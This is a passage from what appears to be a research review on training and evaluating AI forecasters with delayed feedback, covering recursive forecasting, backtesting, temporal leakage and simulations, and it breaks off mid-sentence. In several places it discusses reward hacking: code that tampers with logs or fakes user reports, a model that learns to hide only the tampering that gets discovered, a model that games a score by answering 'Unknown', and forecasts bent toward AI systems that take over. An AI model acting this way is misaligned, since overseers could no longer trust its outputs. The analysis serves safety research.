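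The September forecast is a better training target than the August one because it draws on another month of polls and news. Good forecasts also don't drift predictably. If in August the September forecast is equally likely to be 80% or 40%, the August forecast should be 60%. When a model's forecasts tend to rise from August to September, its August forecasts are too low, and training can correct this before the election.

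TD learning still needs real outcomes, and in its basic form they take a long time to affect the earliest forecasts. Suppose a learner forecasting elections keeps one estimate each for August, September and October. The result of the 2028 election corrects only the October estimate. In 2032 the September estimate moves towards the corrected October one, and the correction doesn't reach the August estimate until 2036. Learning is much faster if the learner can practise on thousands of shorter questions and generalise from them, or practise on simulated games that finish in seconds.

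The AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a related proposal, Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, in April 2026. Arun considers a model that can make good long-range forecasts but cares only about rewards it will receive soon after answering. In his fictional example, developers have trained a model called Requiem on questions that resolve within about a month. For questions that take longer to resolve, they rewarded it immediately, based on how good its answer looked. Its forecasts a week or a month ahead are excellent, but when someone asks it in August 2032 about the presidential election in November, it produces polished reasoning that turns out to be wrong.

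Arun suggests splitting the three months into steps that are short enough for the model to care about. With invented forecasts and the squared error as the score, the chain would run as follows:

- 7 August: the developers ask the model what it will say in September about its October forecast. It answers 60%.
- 7 September: they ask what it will forecast in October. It answers 70%, so the August answer scores (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01.
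- 7 October: they ask who will win. The model gives the candidate 80%, so the September answer also scores 0.01.
- 7 November: the candidate wins, and the October answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

Every answer gets its score after one month. The October forecast is scored against the result, so a model trying to score well will make it as accurate as possible. The September forecast is scored against the October one, and the best way to predict an accurate October forecast is to predict the result. The same reasoning applies in August. If the model could foresee a mistake in its October forecast, by October it would have a reason to avoid that mistake. The developers explain all of this to the model. Unlike in TD learning, the main aim is to get a capable model to use the skill it already has, so Arun hopes the method might work fairly well even before any training.

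The argument depends on a true result at the end of the chain. Without one, the model could give any forecasts that agreed with one another. Arun also worries that if AI systems might take over before a question resolves, and so control the final score, the model may answer in whatever way those systems would reward. A flawed final measurement can also skew the answer. If developers ask which method of detecting misaligned AI will work best, and judge the methods on test models they built themselves, the forecaster has an incentive to recommend one that does well on the test models, even if it would miss real misalignment.

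Biases can build up along the chain. Suppose the model shades each forecast upwards by 4 percentage points. If the evidence supports 60%, its October forecast will be 64%. In September it will predict that forecast and add 4 points, giving 68%, and in August it will give 72%. Each monthly comparison shows a gap of only 4 points, although the August forecast is 12 points too high. Arun shows that such a bias grows linearly under a Brier score and exponentially under a log score. He also points out that every step yields a visible error, which training can penalise. But detecting a 4-point bias amid normal changes in the forecasts takes many questions, and a ten-year forecast in monthly steps has 120 places for a bias to enter, so even a tenth of a point per step would add up to 12 points.

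A forecast can also make itself come true. A published election forecast may affect how people vote. In another of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. It predicts that most will speed up, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the prediction comes true. This is a problem for any accurate scoring method, even one that waits for the outcome, because the forecast will get an excellent score.

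The method has two further conditions. Developers must not train another AI system to obtain favourable forecasts, because that system could learn to tamper with the measurements. The model must also believe that developers will score it as they have described. Arun reports no experiment, so it is unclear whether any of this works in practice. The argument also assumes that the model is motivated by reward within a short time, so the method would not help with a model that simply tries to please the person asking.

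### Agreement among forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into groups and paying each forecaster according to how close their answer is to the median of another group. The payments don't depend on the outcome, so nobody has to wait for it, and the method also works for questions that never resolve, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted.

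The method works only if the forecasters cannot coordinate and each expects the other group to look for the true answer. The most obvious way to predict the other group's conclusion is then to work out the answer carefully. Karger and colleagues compared the method with ordinary scoring on questions that did resolve, and found that it produced forecasts of similar accuracy. This result is encouraging for questions that informed people can answer, but it is weaker evidence for questions a decade ahead, where a whole field may be mistaken.

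Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) developed a market version in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Traders report their probabilities one at a time, and each can see all the earlier reports. After each report, the market may close at random. The last report takes the place of the outcome, and the market pays all but a few of the traders according to how well their reports predicted it. The last trader has seen everyone else's reports and can add private information, so the final report should be better informed than the earlier ones. The paper proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can gain much by lying if everyone else is honest. But if traders expect the final report to be 50% whatever the evidence, they earn the most by reporting 50% too.

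Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets both reward people for matching a consensus, so neither can correct an error in that consensus. Suppose an analyst has good evidence that a bank has a 40% chance of failing, but expects the other forecasters to say 10%. Under reciprocal scoring with squared error, she expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 40% and none for reporting 10%. If the outcome decided her score, she would minimize her expected penalty by reporting 40%, because squared error is a proper scoring rule. A self-resolving market gives her an incentive to report her estimate only if she expects her report to persuade later traders or expects them to find the same evidence.

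Adding forecasters doesn't help. If each forecast contains a shared error b and a private error of typical size σ, then the average of n forecasts has

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

If forecasters share an error of 10 percentage points and each also has a private error of 20, a single forecaster is typically off by about 22 points and the average of 100 forecasters by about 10. The averages of two such groups with the same shared error would usually be within about three points of each other. They agree because the private errors have averaged out, and they would agree just as closely if the shared error were larger. AI systems that learned from similar data are likely to share many errors, so a panel of them might agree very closely and still be wrong.

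### Judging the reasoning

One can judge an answer by how the system reached it, without comparing the answer with anything. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), who worked at the research organisation Ought, propose building AI systems out of steps that people can understand and rewarding each step for being sound. To forecast the effect of a new tax, a system might list similar taxes, look up what happened after each, judge how well each case fits and combine the results. Reviewers can check all these steps on the same day, whether the forecast concerns next month or 2050.

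Stuhlmüller and Byun see process-based supervision as especially useful for long-range forecasting, policy and other work where outcomes arrive too late to train on. They also think it is safer, because rewarding a system only for results gives it an incentive to make those results look good. Process-based supervision removes the feedback delay but takes more work to check, because people or trusted AI systems have to read the reasoning. It works only if they can recognise a good step.

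Reviewers may reward reasoning for sounding plausible, which is how Requiem, the model in Arun's story, learned to write impressive but inaccurate forecasts. Checking each step separately makes this harder, because a reviewer can look up whether a cited tax existed and how much it raised. But judging whether a past case is relevant to a new one often requires knowledge that comes only from outcomes. Small chances of error also compound. An argument that depends on ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, has only about a 60% chance of being right.

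Reviewers could test their judgement on questions that resolve quickly by checking whether the reasoning they rated highly led to more accurate forecasts. If it did, that would be good evidence that their ratings are reliable on similar questions with longer horizons. It would be weaker evidence for questions where different considerations matter, as when a forecast for next month depends mainly on current trends and a forecast for 2050 on new technology.

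The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrates the trade-off with an AI system that writes software. Developers can read its code and ask it to explain its decisions, or they can run the code and see how users react in the first hour. He thinks running the code is extremely helpful, and that it helps more when the programmer is better, so a system reviewed only on its process may be at a disadvantage. But rewarding results favours code that hides evidence of trouble, tampers with logs or fakes user reports.

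Waiting longer before giving the reward doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose developers discover some of the tampering months later and train the system not to repeat it. Christiano points out that the system might learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that someone will later discover. In the second case, the longer delay would have taught the system to pursue longer-term goals. This is an argument for process-based supervision even where outcomes are available. Where outcomes are decades away, developers who reject process-based supervision still need some other way to score answers early.

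### From quick tasks to slow ones

Developers could also leave slow tasks out of training and rely on what a system learns from quick ones. Christiano discussed this with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in 2021. Christiano had warned that training by trial and error would make AI systems better at achieving what people can easily measure than what they really want, for example better at reducing reported crimes than at reducing crime.

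Ngo replied that training by trial and error on real-world tasks with long feedback loops is very hard. He thought developers would more likely teach systems to reason well on quick tasks and then have them apply that reasoning to slow ones. He saw little reason for a system with a detailed understanding of the world to favour easily measured goals. He argued that people who are given instructions in a new field quickly grasp its more sophisticated concepts and pursue those as well.

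Christiano asked whether a system that makes good predictions over 1, 10 and 100 minutes would also make good predictions over 1,000. He considered this an open empirical question but thought such transfer plausible. Training on horizons from one second to one month would already span six orders of magnitude, and extending to two years would add only about one more. He worried about which goal would transfer. A system that has learned to do what its instructors would rate highly may keep seeking high ratings over longer periods, and this could look the same as following their instructions.

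Ngo thought that making a task longer usually turns it into a different task. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes, for example, has very little in common with reducing it over a year, and he thought the same was true of increasing someone's wealth or knowledge. He thought predictions might be an exception, because "predict accurately" is a natural idea that carries over easily from simulations to reality. Christiano agreed that making money over 100 minutes is very different from making it over a year, but he thought developers would have a strong incentive to train on longer tasks because the short version is almost useless. He expected a model trained on one-day forecasts to fail at first on forecasts of 10 or 100 days, but perhaps to improve greatly after a moderate amount of further training. He also mentioned temporal-difference (TD) learning as a way to extend horizons.

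Much of their disagreement concerned how people would notice if the transfer had gone wrong. Ngo separated measurements cheap enough to use as training feedback from those affordable only for judging a system already in use. Training needs scores for an enormous number of answers, while a deployed system needs only a few thorough evaluations, each of which another participant suggested could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a training score. These evaluations can also cover a much longer period. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines to spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. Because a system would not have been trained to fool these studies, doing well in them would be evidence that it had learned to follow instructions.

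Christiano accepted the distinction but expected a much smaller gap, because developers would design their training so that systems did well in the later evaluations. He also doubted that passing those evaluations would prove much. If training used human ratings after one week, evaluations used ratings after one year, and people cared about how they would rate the results after 100 years, he saw a significant chance that systems would do well for a year but not indefinitely. A system aiming for high ratings and one aiming to help could both look good throughout that year, so developers could not use the evaluation to tell which training method had produced the better goals.

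Ngo answered that selection over such long periods is weak. He argued that people have achieved almost everything by deliberate design plus trial and error over days or weeks, because a method that takes a year per attempt allows few attempts. He therefore thought that a system that worked well for a year would either be well designed or be deceiving people deliberately, rather than having learned to fool the one-year evaluation through long trial and error. The mathematics of delayed feedback supports Ngo on the number of attempts, but Christiano thought a capable model might need only a little data to change what it aims at, so his concern doesn't require many attempts.

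Neither Christiano nor Ngo claimed to know how AI systems would generalise. Christiano put the chance of good generalisation, if people really tried, at no less than 25% to 50% and no more than 50% to 75%. They agree most about forecasting, where both thought that skill might carry over to longer horizons. They disagree most about tasks such as running a business or reducing crime, where a system acts on the world and can influence the measurements. For these tasks, Ngo's slower evaluations also come after people have put the system to work, so they can only inform the decision about whether to keep using it.

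Another reason Christiano expected a small gap was that he thought it quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. Their outcomes are already known, so a model could train on them without waiting a year for each result.

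## Experiments that train language models on resolved events

Researchers who build AI forecasters already train them on past events, much as Christiano suggested. A language model's training data stop at some date, called its training cutoff, and the model doesn't know what happened afterwards. If the cutoff is June 2025, a trainer in October 2026 can ask the model who will win an election held in November 2025 and score the answer at once, because the trainer already knows the result. Forecasters call this backtesting.

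*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal test as asking about events that have not happened yet and waiting for them to resolve. That can take months or years, so researchers who want quick comparisons between models use backtests, which ask about events that have already resolved. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for training on past events.

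### The longest clean horizon

A backtest needs outcomes from after the cutoff, so that the model can't have read about them, and from before today, so that the trainer knows the answer. If C is the cutoff and N is today's date, then

longest clean horizon = N − C

If a model's training data ends in June 2025, the longest forecast that a trainer can check in December 2026 covers 18 months. Telling the model to answer as if it were 2020 does not lengthen the horizon, because the model has read about the five years since then. A question that resolves in December 2025 still tests a forecast of only six months, or one month if the trainer also supplies news articles up to November.

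Testing uses up part of the window. For a fair test, the model must not have learned anything from the test period, so the training questions have to resolve before the test forecasts begin:

training horizon + test horizon ≤ N − C

An 18-month window allows nine months for each horizon if the two are equal. It contains 18 separate one-month periods but only one 18-month period, so the same wars, recessions and elections affect all the forecasts at the longest horizon, as with the unemployment forecasts for 1,000 towns in a single year.

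A model's backtesting window grows by one day every day, but developers keep replacing their models. Paleka and colleagues show that cutoffs have moved closer to release dates and that new models come out faster, which leaves a shorter window for the newest ones. If developers began to update models continuously, backtesting might become impossible. A researcher who wanted a ten-year window could keep a model from 2025, but would have to wait until 2035.

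A model trained only on old text could get around this limit. If its training data ended in 2016, a trainer could already score its ten-year forecasts. Training on one decade and testing on the next would require a cutoff in 2006. Researchers have built models with training data split by date, but Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, argue that a model whose training data predates all the answers is too outdated to stand in for a current one. They object to using such a model as a reference when auditing a newer one, which leaves open whether an old-text model could learn something about ten-year forecasting that also helps a current model. Even if it could, the ten-year outcomes would all come from the same decade, which included the COVID-19 pandemic.

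### Three backtests

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues at Lightning Rod Labs took news articles published up to a given date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A separate model then searched later articles for the answers. The model in training, Qwen3-32B, made four attempts at each question, and the algorithm favoured attempts that scored above the average of the four. Training used 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and horizons from a few days to several weeks.

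Turtel and colleagues tested the model on forecasts made from February 2025 onwards. They used 500 questions generated in the same way and 293 that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

| Forecaster | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
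| Qwen3-235B, about seven times as large | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the untrained model did barely better than that. Training can greatly improve such a weak forecaster just by making it less overconfident and teaching it how often the answer is no. On the Metaculus questions, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. If 20% of a set of questions resolve yes, always answering 20% scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Turtel and colleagues did not compare their model with a constant forecast like this, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better judgement about individual events.

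The forecasting company Mantic described its experiment in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post on the website of Thinking Machines, whose training service it used. Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?". Research agents had gathered background material for each question. The model described several scenarios, each with its own distribution for when the event would happen, and a tool used these to calculate the probability that it would happen before the deadline.

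Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The tournament's score for a forecast that gives probability p to what actually happened is

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

The score is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for certainty in the right answer. Training raised the average score from 38.6 to 45.8, which corresponds to raising a typical probability for the true outcome from about 65% to 69%. Both averages are well above the 22.3 that a constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of yes answers in the previous tournament, would have scored. The trained model finished slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models. Without the background research and the scenario tool, training added three points instead of seven.

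Lightning Rod Labs and Mantic each reported tests of their own models and have a commercial interest in good results. Lightning Rod Labs has published its data and trained model, so others can repeat its tests, and Mantic has published its list of test questions.

Chandak and colleagues wanted to move beyond yes-or-no questions. When yes and no are equally likely, a model has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so training often rewards bad reasoning. The researchers used about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, and had language models write, check and filter questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They kept 52,183 of about 745,000 candidate questions as a data set called OpenForesight. Creating it and the test questions, including the checks, cost about $3,000.

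The model in training had to give both a name and the probability q that the name was right. Its Brier score, where higher is better in this version, was

1 − (1 − q)² if right, −q² if wrong

A model that always answers with a confidence of zero scores zero. A model trained only on this score exploited this by answering "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions, with almost no confidence. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a reward of 1 for a correct name, which cut these answers to about 4%.

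They then tested the trained model on 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025, giving it news articles published up to one month before each resolution. Although it has only 8 billion parameters, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points.

All the models did worse on the August questions than on the May ones. Chandak and colleagues had expected forecasts further into the future to be harder. The news for every question stopped one month before its resolution date, however, so the August outcomes were further from the models' training cutoffs but no further from the latest available news. The decline may therefore show how fast a model's background knowledge goes out of date, or the August questions may have been harder for other reasons.

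Chandak and colleagues also examined forecasts for events up to 2028. Nobody can score these for accuracy yet, so they checked whether the forecasts were consistent with one another. For example, the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't should add up to 100%. They used ten such checks and two measures of inconsistency, one of them based on the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against contradictory forecasts. The main text of the paper reports improvements of 44% and 19% on the two measures, but the appendix reports only 15% and 4%. It also shows that on the check that the two probabilities add up to 100%, the model was 46% and 37% worse after training.

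Even a large improvement in consistency would be weak evidence of skill at long-range forecasting. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier research in which consistency correlated strongly with accuracy, but a model can pass the check just described without any information about the future. It only has to give every event in a list of unrelated events an 80% chance and its opposite 20%.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, reports that training on events after the cutoff made a 1.5-billion-parameter model better at forecasting than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Levy compared the forecasts with market prices rather than outcomes, so a model that reproduced the market's mistakes would also have scored well.

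### Waiting a day for the outcome

In a backtest, the reward arrives as soon as the model answers. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that waits for real outcomes. It runs on a daily cycle:

1. During the day, a program collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. Filters remove unsuitable questions, and the program picks 500 that cover a balanced range of topics.
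2. At 20:00, the model searches the web and forecasts events that should resolve the next day. It makes four attempts at each question, and the system stores every search, the reasoning and the final probability.
3. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes and adds the rewards to the stored attempts. The reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that better forecasts earn more.
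4. The system updates the model with the completed attempts, and the updated model makes later forecasts.

Over five days, the system could not retrieve answers to an average of 35.65% of the questions by the second evening. Some websites had not yet published the results, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discarded these questions, though they note that many of the answers might have turned up a day or two later. Discarding them can cause the early-resolution bias described above.

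Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. Assuming the share of missing answers stayed the same, each model learned from about 2,600 questions. The researchers saved a copy of each model after each day and tested the originals and all the copies on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the models could not have seen them, but they could read prediction markets. Some of the gain may therefore come from getting better at finding and copying the markets' forecasts.

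FutureWorld is the only one of these four experiments in which feedback was delayed, and the delay was always about one day. It shows that a model can learn from stored forecasts after a short wait, but not how much the wait slowed its learning. To measure that, researchers could train identical models on the same questions and delay the rewards by one day for one model, one week for another and one month for a third. This would vary the delay while keeping the noise and the effort of checking the same.

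A version of FutureWorld for one-year forecasts could still receive results every evening after the first year. But eight rounds of forecasts, each building on the results of the previous round, would take eight years instead of eight days.

### How the answers leak

Backtesting avoids the wait but introduces temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. Sometimes the choice of questions alone reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest in 2025 could include this question because her death in 2022 resolved it as no. Nobody could have confirmed a yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

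Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in a similar way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This rules out backtesting on long-range questions that happened to resolve early. For example, the question of whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 would be excluded even if the war has already begun, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2036.

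Questions written from news reports have another weakness, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One data set asked whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimated, subjectively by their own account, that over 90% of the data set was too specific in this way. A simple classifier from 2021 answered more than 80% of the data set's yes-or-no questions correctly without any information about the events.

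Leakage can also harm training. More than 40% of the questions that passed the earlier filters for OpenForesight contained the answer in their text. A model trained on unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, probably because it had learned to look for clues to the answer in the question. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, therefore makes careful filtering central to its method.

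Search engines can also cause leaks, because many backtests let the model search for news from before the forecast date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran searches for about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, using date filters to exclude anything from after each question opened. At least one result contained major later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered results included a database first published in 2017, but its editors had kept adding launches until 2023.

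El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b answer 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page containing the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the leaky ones. That difference is almost twice the improvement that Turtel and colleagues obtained by training on Metaculus questions, although the models and questions were different. If a backtest ignores leaks, a model's score could therefore improve because the search got better, even if its forecasting did not.

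Among pages that the filters should have restricted to 2021 or 2022, about 47% contained later information, compared with about 27% for 2025. Older pages have had more time to change. A backtest of five-year forecasts has to start from an older date than a backtest of one-week forecasts, so its search results are likely to contain more leaks.

Stated cutoffs are not reliable either. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 could give the date of a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when told that its cutoff was November. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a visit. Even so, they recommend treating a model's release date as the only strict limit. The Qwen3 models came out in April 2025 without an official cutoff. Some outcomes in *Future-as-Label* predate their release, so one can't completely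 rule out that Qwen3-32B's original training data covered them. Its poor score before the experiment's training suggests that it retained little of that information.

A model can also learn about later events from its forecasting training. If it first learns who won an election, it can easily forecast the primaries that came before. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test covers April to June 2025. The background research for a training question from autumn 2025 may well mention what happened in May. Mantic says that the model had not seen the test questions, but does not describe any step to deal with this overlap. In *Future-as-Label*, the forecast dates of the training and test questions don't overlap, but a training question from late January with a horizon of several weeks resolves during the test period.

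Sorting the training questions by date prevents later events from revealing the answers to earlier questions, but Paleka and colleagues point out that this only teaches a model to forecast over short horizons. If a model has just trained on outcomes from March 2026, a question dated January 2026 about what will happen by December requires it to forecast only nine months ahead instead of eleven. A trainer who wanted every forecast to cover six months could fit only three successive updates into an 18-month window. Backtesting removes the wait, but under this rule it allows no more updates than training in real time over the same 18 months.

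In practice, the loss may be small for short horizons. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and training in random order. Most of their questions ask for a specific name, and the answer to one question seldom reveals the answer to another. Answers are more likely to contain information about each other when the questions concern a whole economy or a long war.

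### Measuring and correcting leakage

Some researchers try to keep later information out. Chandak and colleagues searched only an archive of monthly news snapshots that nobody could update afterwards. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection for systems that search the live web: a date filter, a language model that checks the results for leaks, limits on the dates that other tools can access, and a block on websites that publish the answers. None of these measures removes what a model learned in its original training.

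In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) look for leaks, meaning information from after the forecast date, in the reasoning a model gives for its forecast. They split the reasoning into separate claims and find the earliest date each could have become public. They then measure each claim's influence by having the model forecast with different subsets of the claims. The leakage rate is the share of this influence that comes from leaked claims.

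They also built a system, TimeSPEC, that removes such claims, searches again for older evidence and bases its final forecast only on claims that pass the check. On 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, the leakage rates were:

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later events | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
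| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Compared with date-filtered search, TimeSPEC worsened the Brier score by at most 0.015. On 827 questions that resolved after the cutoffs, so that the models could not remember the answers, date-filtered search still produced leakage rates of 17% to 19%, which confirms that many leaks come from web pages. TimeSPEC examines only the reasoning that a model writes down, so if a model remembers an outcome and justifies its forecast with respectable older evidence, every claim can pass.

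Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff is an unreliable test for memorised answers, because a model can do better on older questions without having read the answers. Zhang and Stadie applied this check to five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still failed, doing better on the earlier questions because their general knowledge was fresher. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of data from the backtest alone can separate this legitimate advantage from leakage.

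They propose two ways to add the missing information. If the exact cutoff is known, one can compare questions that resolved just before it with questions that resolved just after. General knowledge goes out of date gradually, so a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff points to leakage. Otherwise one can compare the model with another that has an earlier cutoff and can't have seen any of the answers:

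inflation = (change in the model's error) − (change in the clean model's error)

Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it, while the clean model's score goes from 0.18 to 0.21 over the same periods. The first model's error rose by 0.05 more than the clean model's, so leakage improved its earlier score by 0.05, and the corrected score is 0.17. The calculation assumes that both models' knowledge goes out of date at the same rate. If the clean model is so weak that recent knowledge hardly helps it, the method overestimates leakage.

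Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a model's score considerably. Suppose an honest forecast would be 40% and the event happens, which gives a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is a three-quarters reduction in error. Zhang and Stadie show that leakage has the largest effect on surprising events that received a lot of coverage. This is a problem for long horizons, because a pandemic or a financial crisis that few people foresaw may dominate the results of a whole decade.

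Backtests may still be useful. The researchers found no significant leakage in five leading models that had looked suspicious on the simple comparison, at least at the cutoffs they tested, although their method could have missed small effects. The method might also allow longer forecasts to be tested on events from before a model's cutoff, if researchers can find a suitable clean model. But it corrects only an average score, and a trainer needs a reward for each answer. Knowing that memory improved the average by 0.05 does not show which answers the model remembered.

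### From weeks to years

These experiments are good evidence that rewards from real outcomes can improve forecasts over days and weeks. The gains appeared across several models, question types and research groups, and FutureWorld's results make it unlikely that leaked answers explain all of the gains. But neither *Future-as-Label* nor the Mantic experiment reports how the gain changes with the forecast horizon, and Turtel and colleagues deliberately mixed horizons during training. Paleka and colleagues warn that models that forecast well at short horizons may not do so at longer ones.

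Some of what the models learned probably carries over to other forecasting horizons. The OpenForesight training also improved calibration on science and general knowledge questions that involve no forecasting, so the model seems to have learned something general about when to be confident. Searching well and weighing conflicting reports should also help at any horizon.

Other lessons could harm long-range forecasts. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each week. Its chance of happening within four weeks is about 4%, and a model trained on such questions will rightly learn to answer "probably not". Over five years the chance is about 93%. A good forecaster would adjust for the longer period, and Mantic's method of forecasting when an event will happen does this automatically. But training on deadlines a few weeks away hardly tests the part of the distribution that covers later years.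 It also gives little reward for understanding things that change slowly, such as the age of a population or the condition of a bridge.

Researchers could already test directly whether training on short-term questions improves longer-term forecasts. They could take a model with a June 2025 cutoff and train it on one-month questions that resolved by the end of that year. In January 2027 they could score its forecasts from January 2026 at one, three, six and twelve months, and compare them with forecasts from the same model without this training. An improvement that persisted at twelve months would strengthen the case for using such models on questions about the next few years. It would also support proposals such as recursive forecasting, which assume that a model already has long-range skill and needs only the right incentive to use it. If the improvement disappeared at horizons beyond three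 months, more training on short-term questions would be unlikely to help with forecasts for 2036.

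## Simulated experiments with delayed consequences

Backtests can only use outcomes that have already happened. In a simulation, an experimenter can choose how much simulated time passes before a consequence appears and still observe it the same day. Researchers have used simulations to study how people handle delayed effects and, more recently, to train AI systems that give advice or run a business.

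### The beer game

In the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed to teach management students, four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. Each week every player fills incoming orders from stock and orders more from the next player up the chain. The beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes a customer costs $1. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not discuss their orders.

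In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987; journal version 1989) analysed eleven games with 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Yet orders at the factory peaked at an average of 32 cases. Players ran up backlogs of 35 cases on average, and then surpluses of 40 as their earlier orders arrived.

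The teams' costs were on average ten times those of a benchmark in which a computer placed the orders by a simple rule, with the best settings Sterman could find. A perfect policy might do better, so the players' loss against the best possible play was at least that large. The computer had the same limited information and delivery times as the players, so the delay alone doesn't explain the loss, which came from how people ordered while they waited.

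The same rule, with different settings, also describes what the players did:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer already on order)

Here a is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and b is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. Costs are lowest when both are 1. The players' average b was 0.34, and only five of the 44 took into account more than two-thirds of the beer they had on order.

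Suppose a shop is 12 cases short, deliveries take four weeks, and a is 1. A player with a b of 1 orders 12 extra cases and then stops. A player with a b of 0.34 orders 12 in the first week, 8 in the second, and smaller amounts in each of the next two. By the time the first delivery arrives, this player has ordered nearly 29 cases to cover a shortage of 12. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

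Most players blamed the swings on outside events, although customer demand had changed only once. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) made sure that everyone knew the distribution of customer demand in advance. Orders still varied more at each step away from the customer, so uncertainty about demand can't be the whole explanation.

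The rules of the beer game fix the delivery time, so the game can't show how much worse a longer wait would be. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) had people adjust a stock on a computer. Their actions also affected the disturbance they were trying to correct, much as a shop that keeps its shelves full might attract more customers. Diehl varied the strength of this side effect and how long it took to appear. People did worse when it was stronger, but Diehl could not show that the length of the delay mattered. The result doesn't show what happens when the main effect of an action takes longer.

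Diehl and Sterman (1995) returned to the same two factors in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*. Many experiments with such games report that delay worsens people's performance, though Diehl's null result shows that not every kind of delay does.

Fu and Gonzalez found in two experiments that people became significantly better at the beer game with repeated play. A game simulates about 36 weeks in about 90 minutes, so a player could finish three in an afternoon and gain experience that would take a real wholesaler two years.

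### Advice rated before the outcome

Companies often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. People usually give these ratings straight after the conversation, but a customer can tell whether advice about a purchase was good only after getting the product. In *RLHS* (short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what a chatbot learns from such early ratings and whether it would learn something better if raters first saw a simulated outcome.

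In their main task, a customer chooses between three products, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all the features, while the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some cases also wants the lowest price. Liang and colleagues measured the value of the result to the customer as follows:

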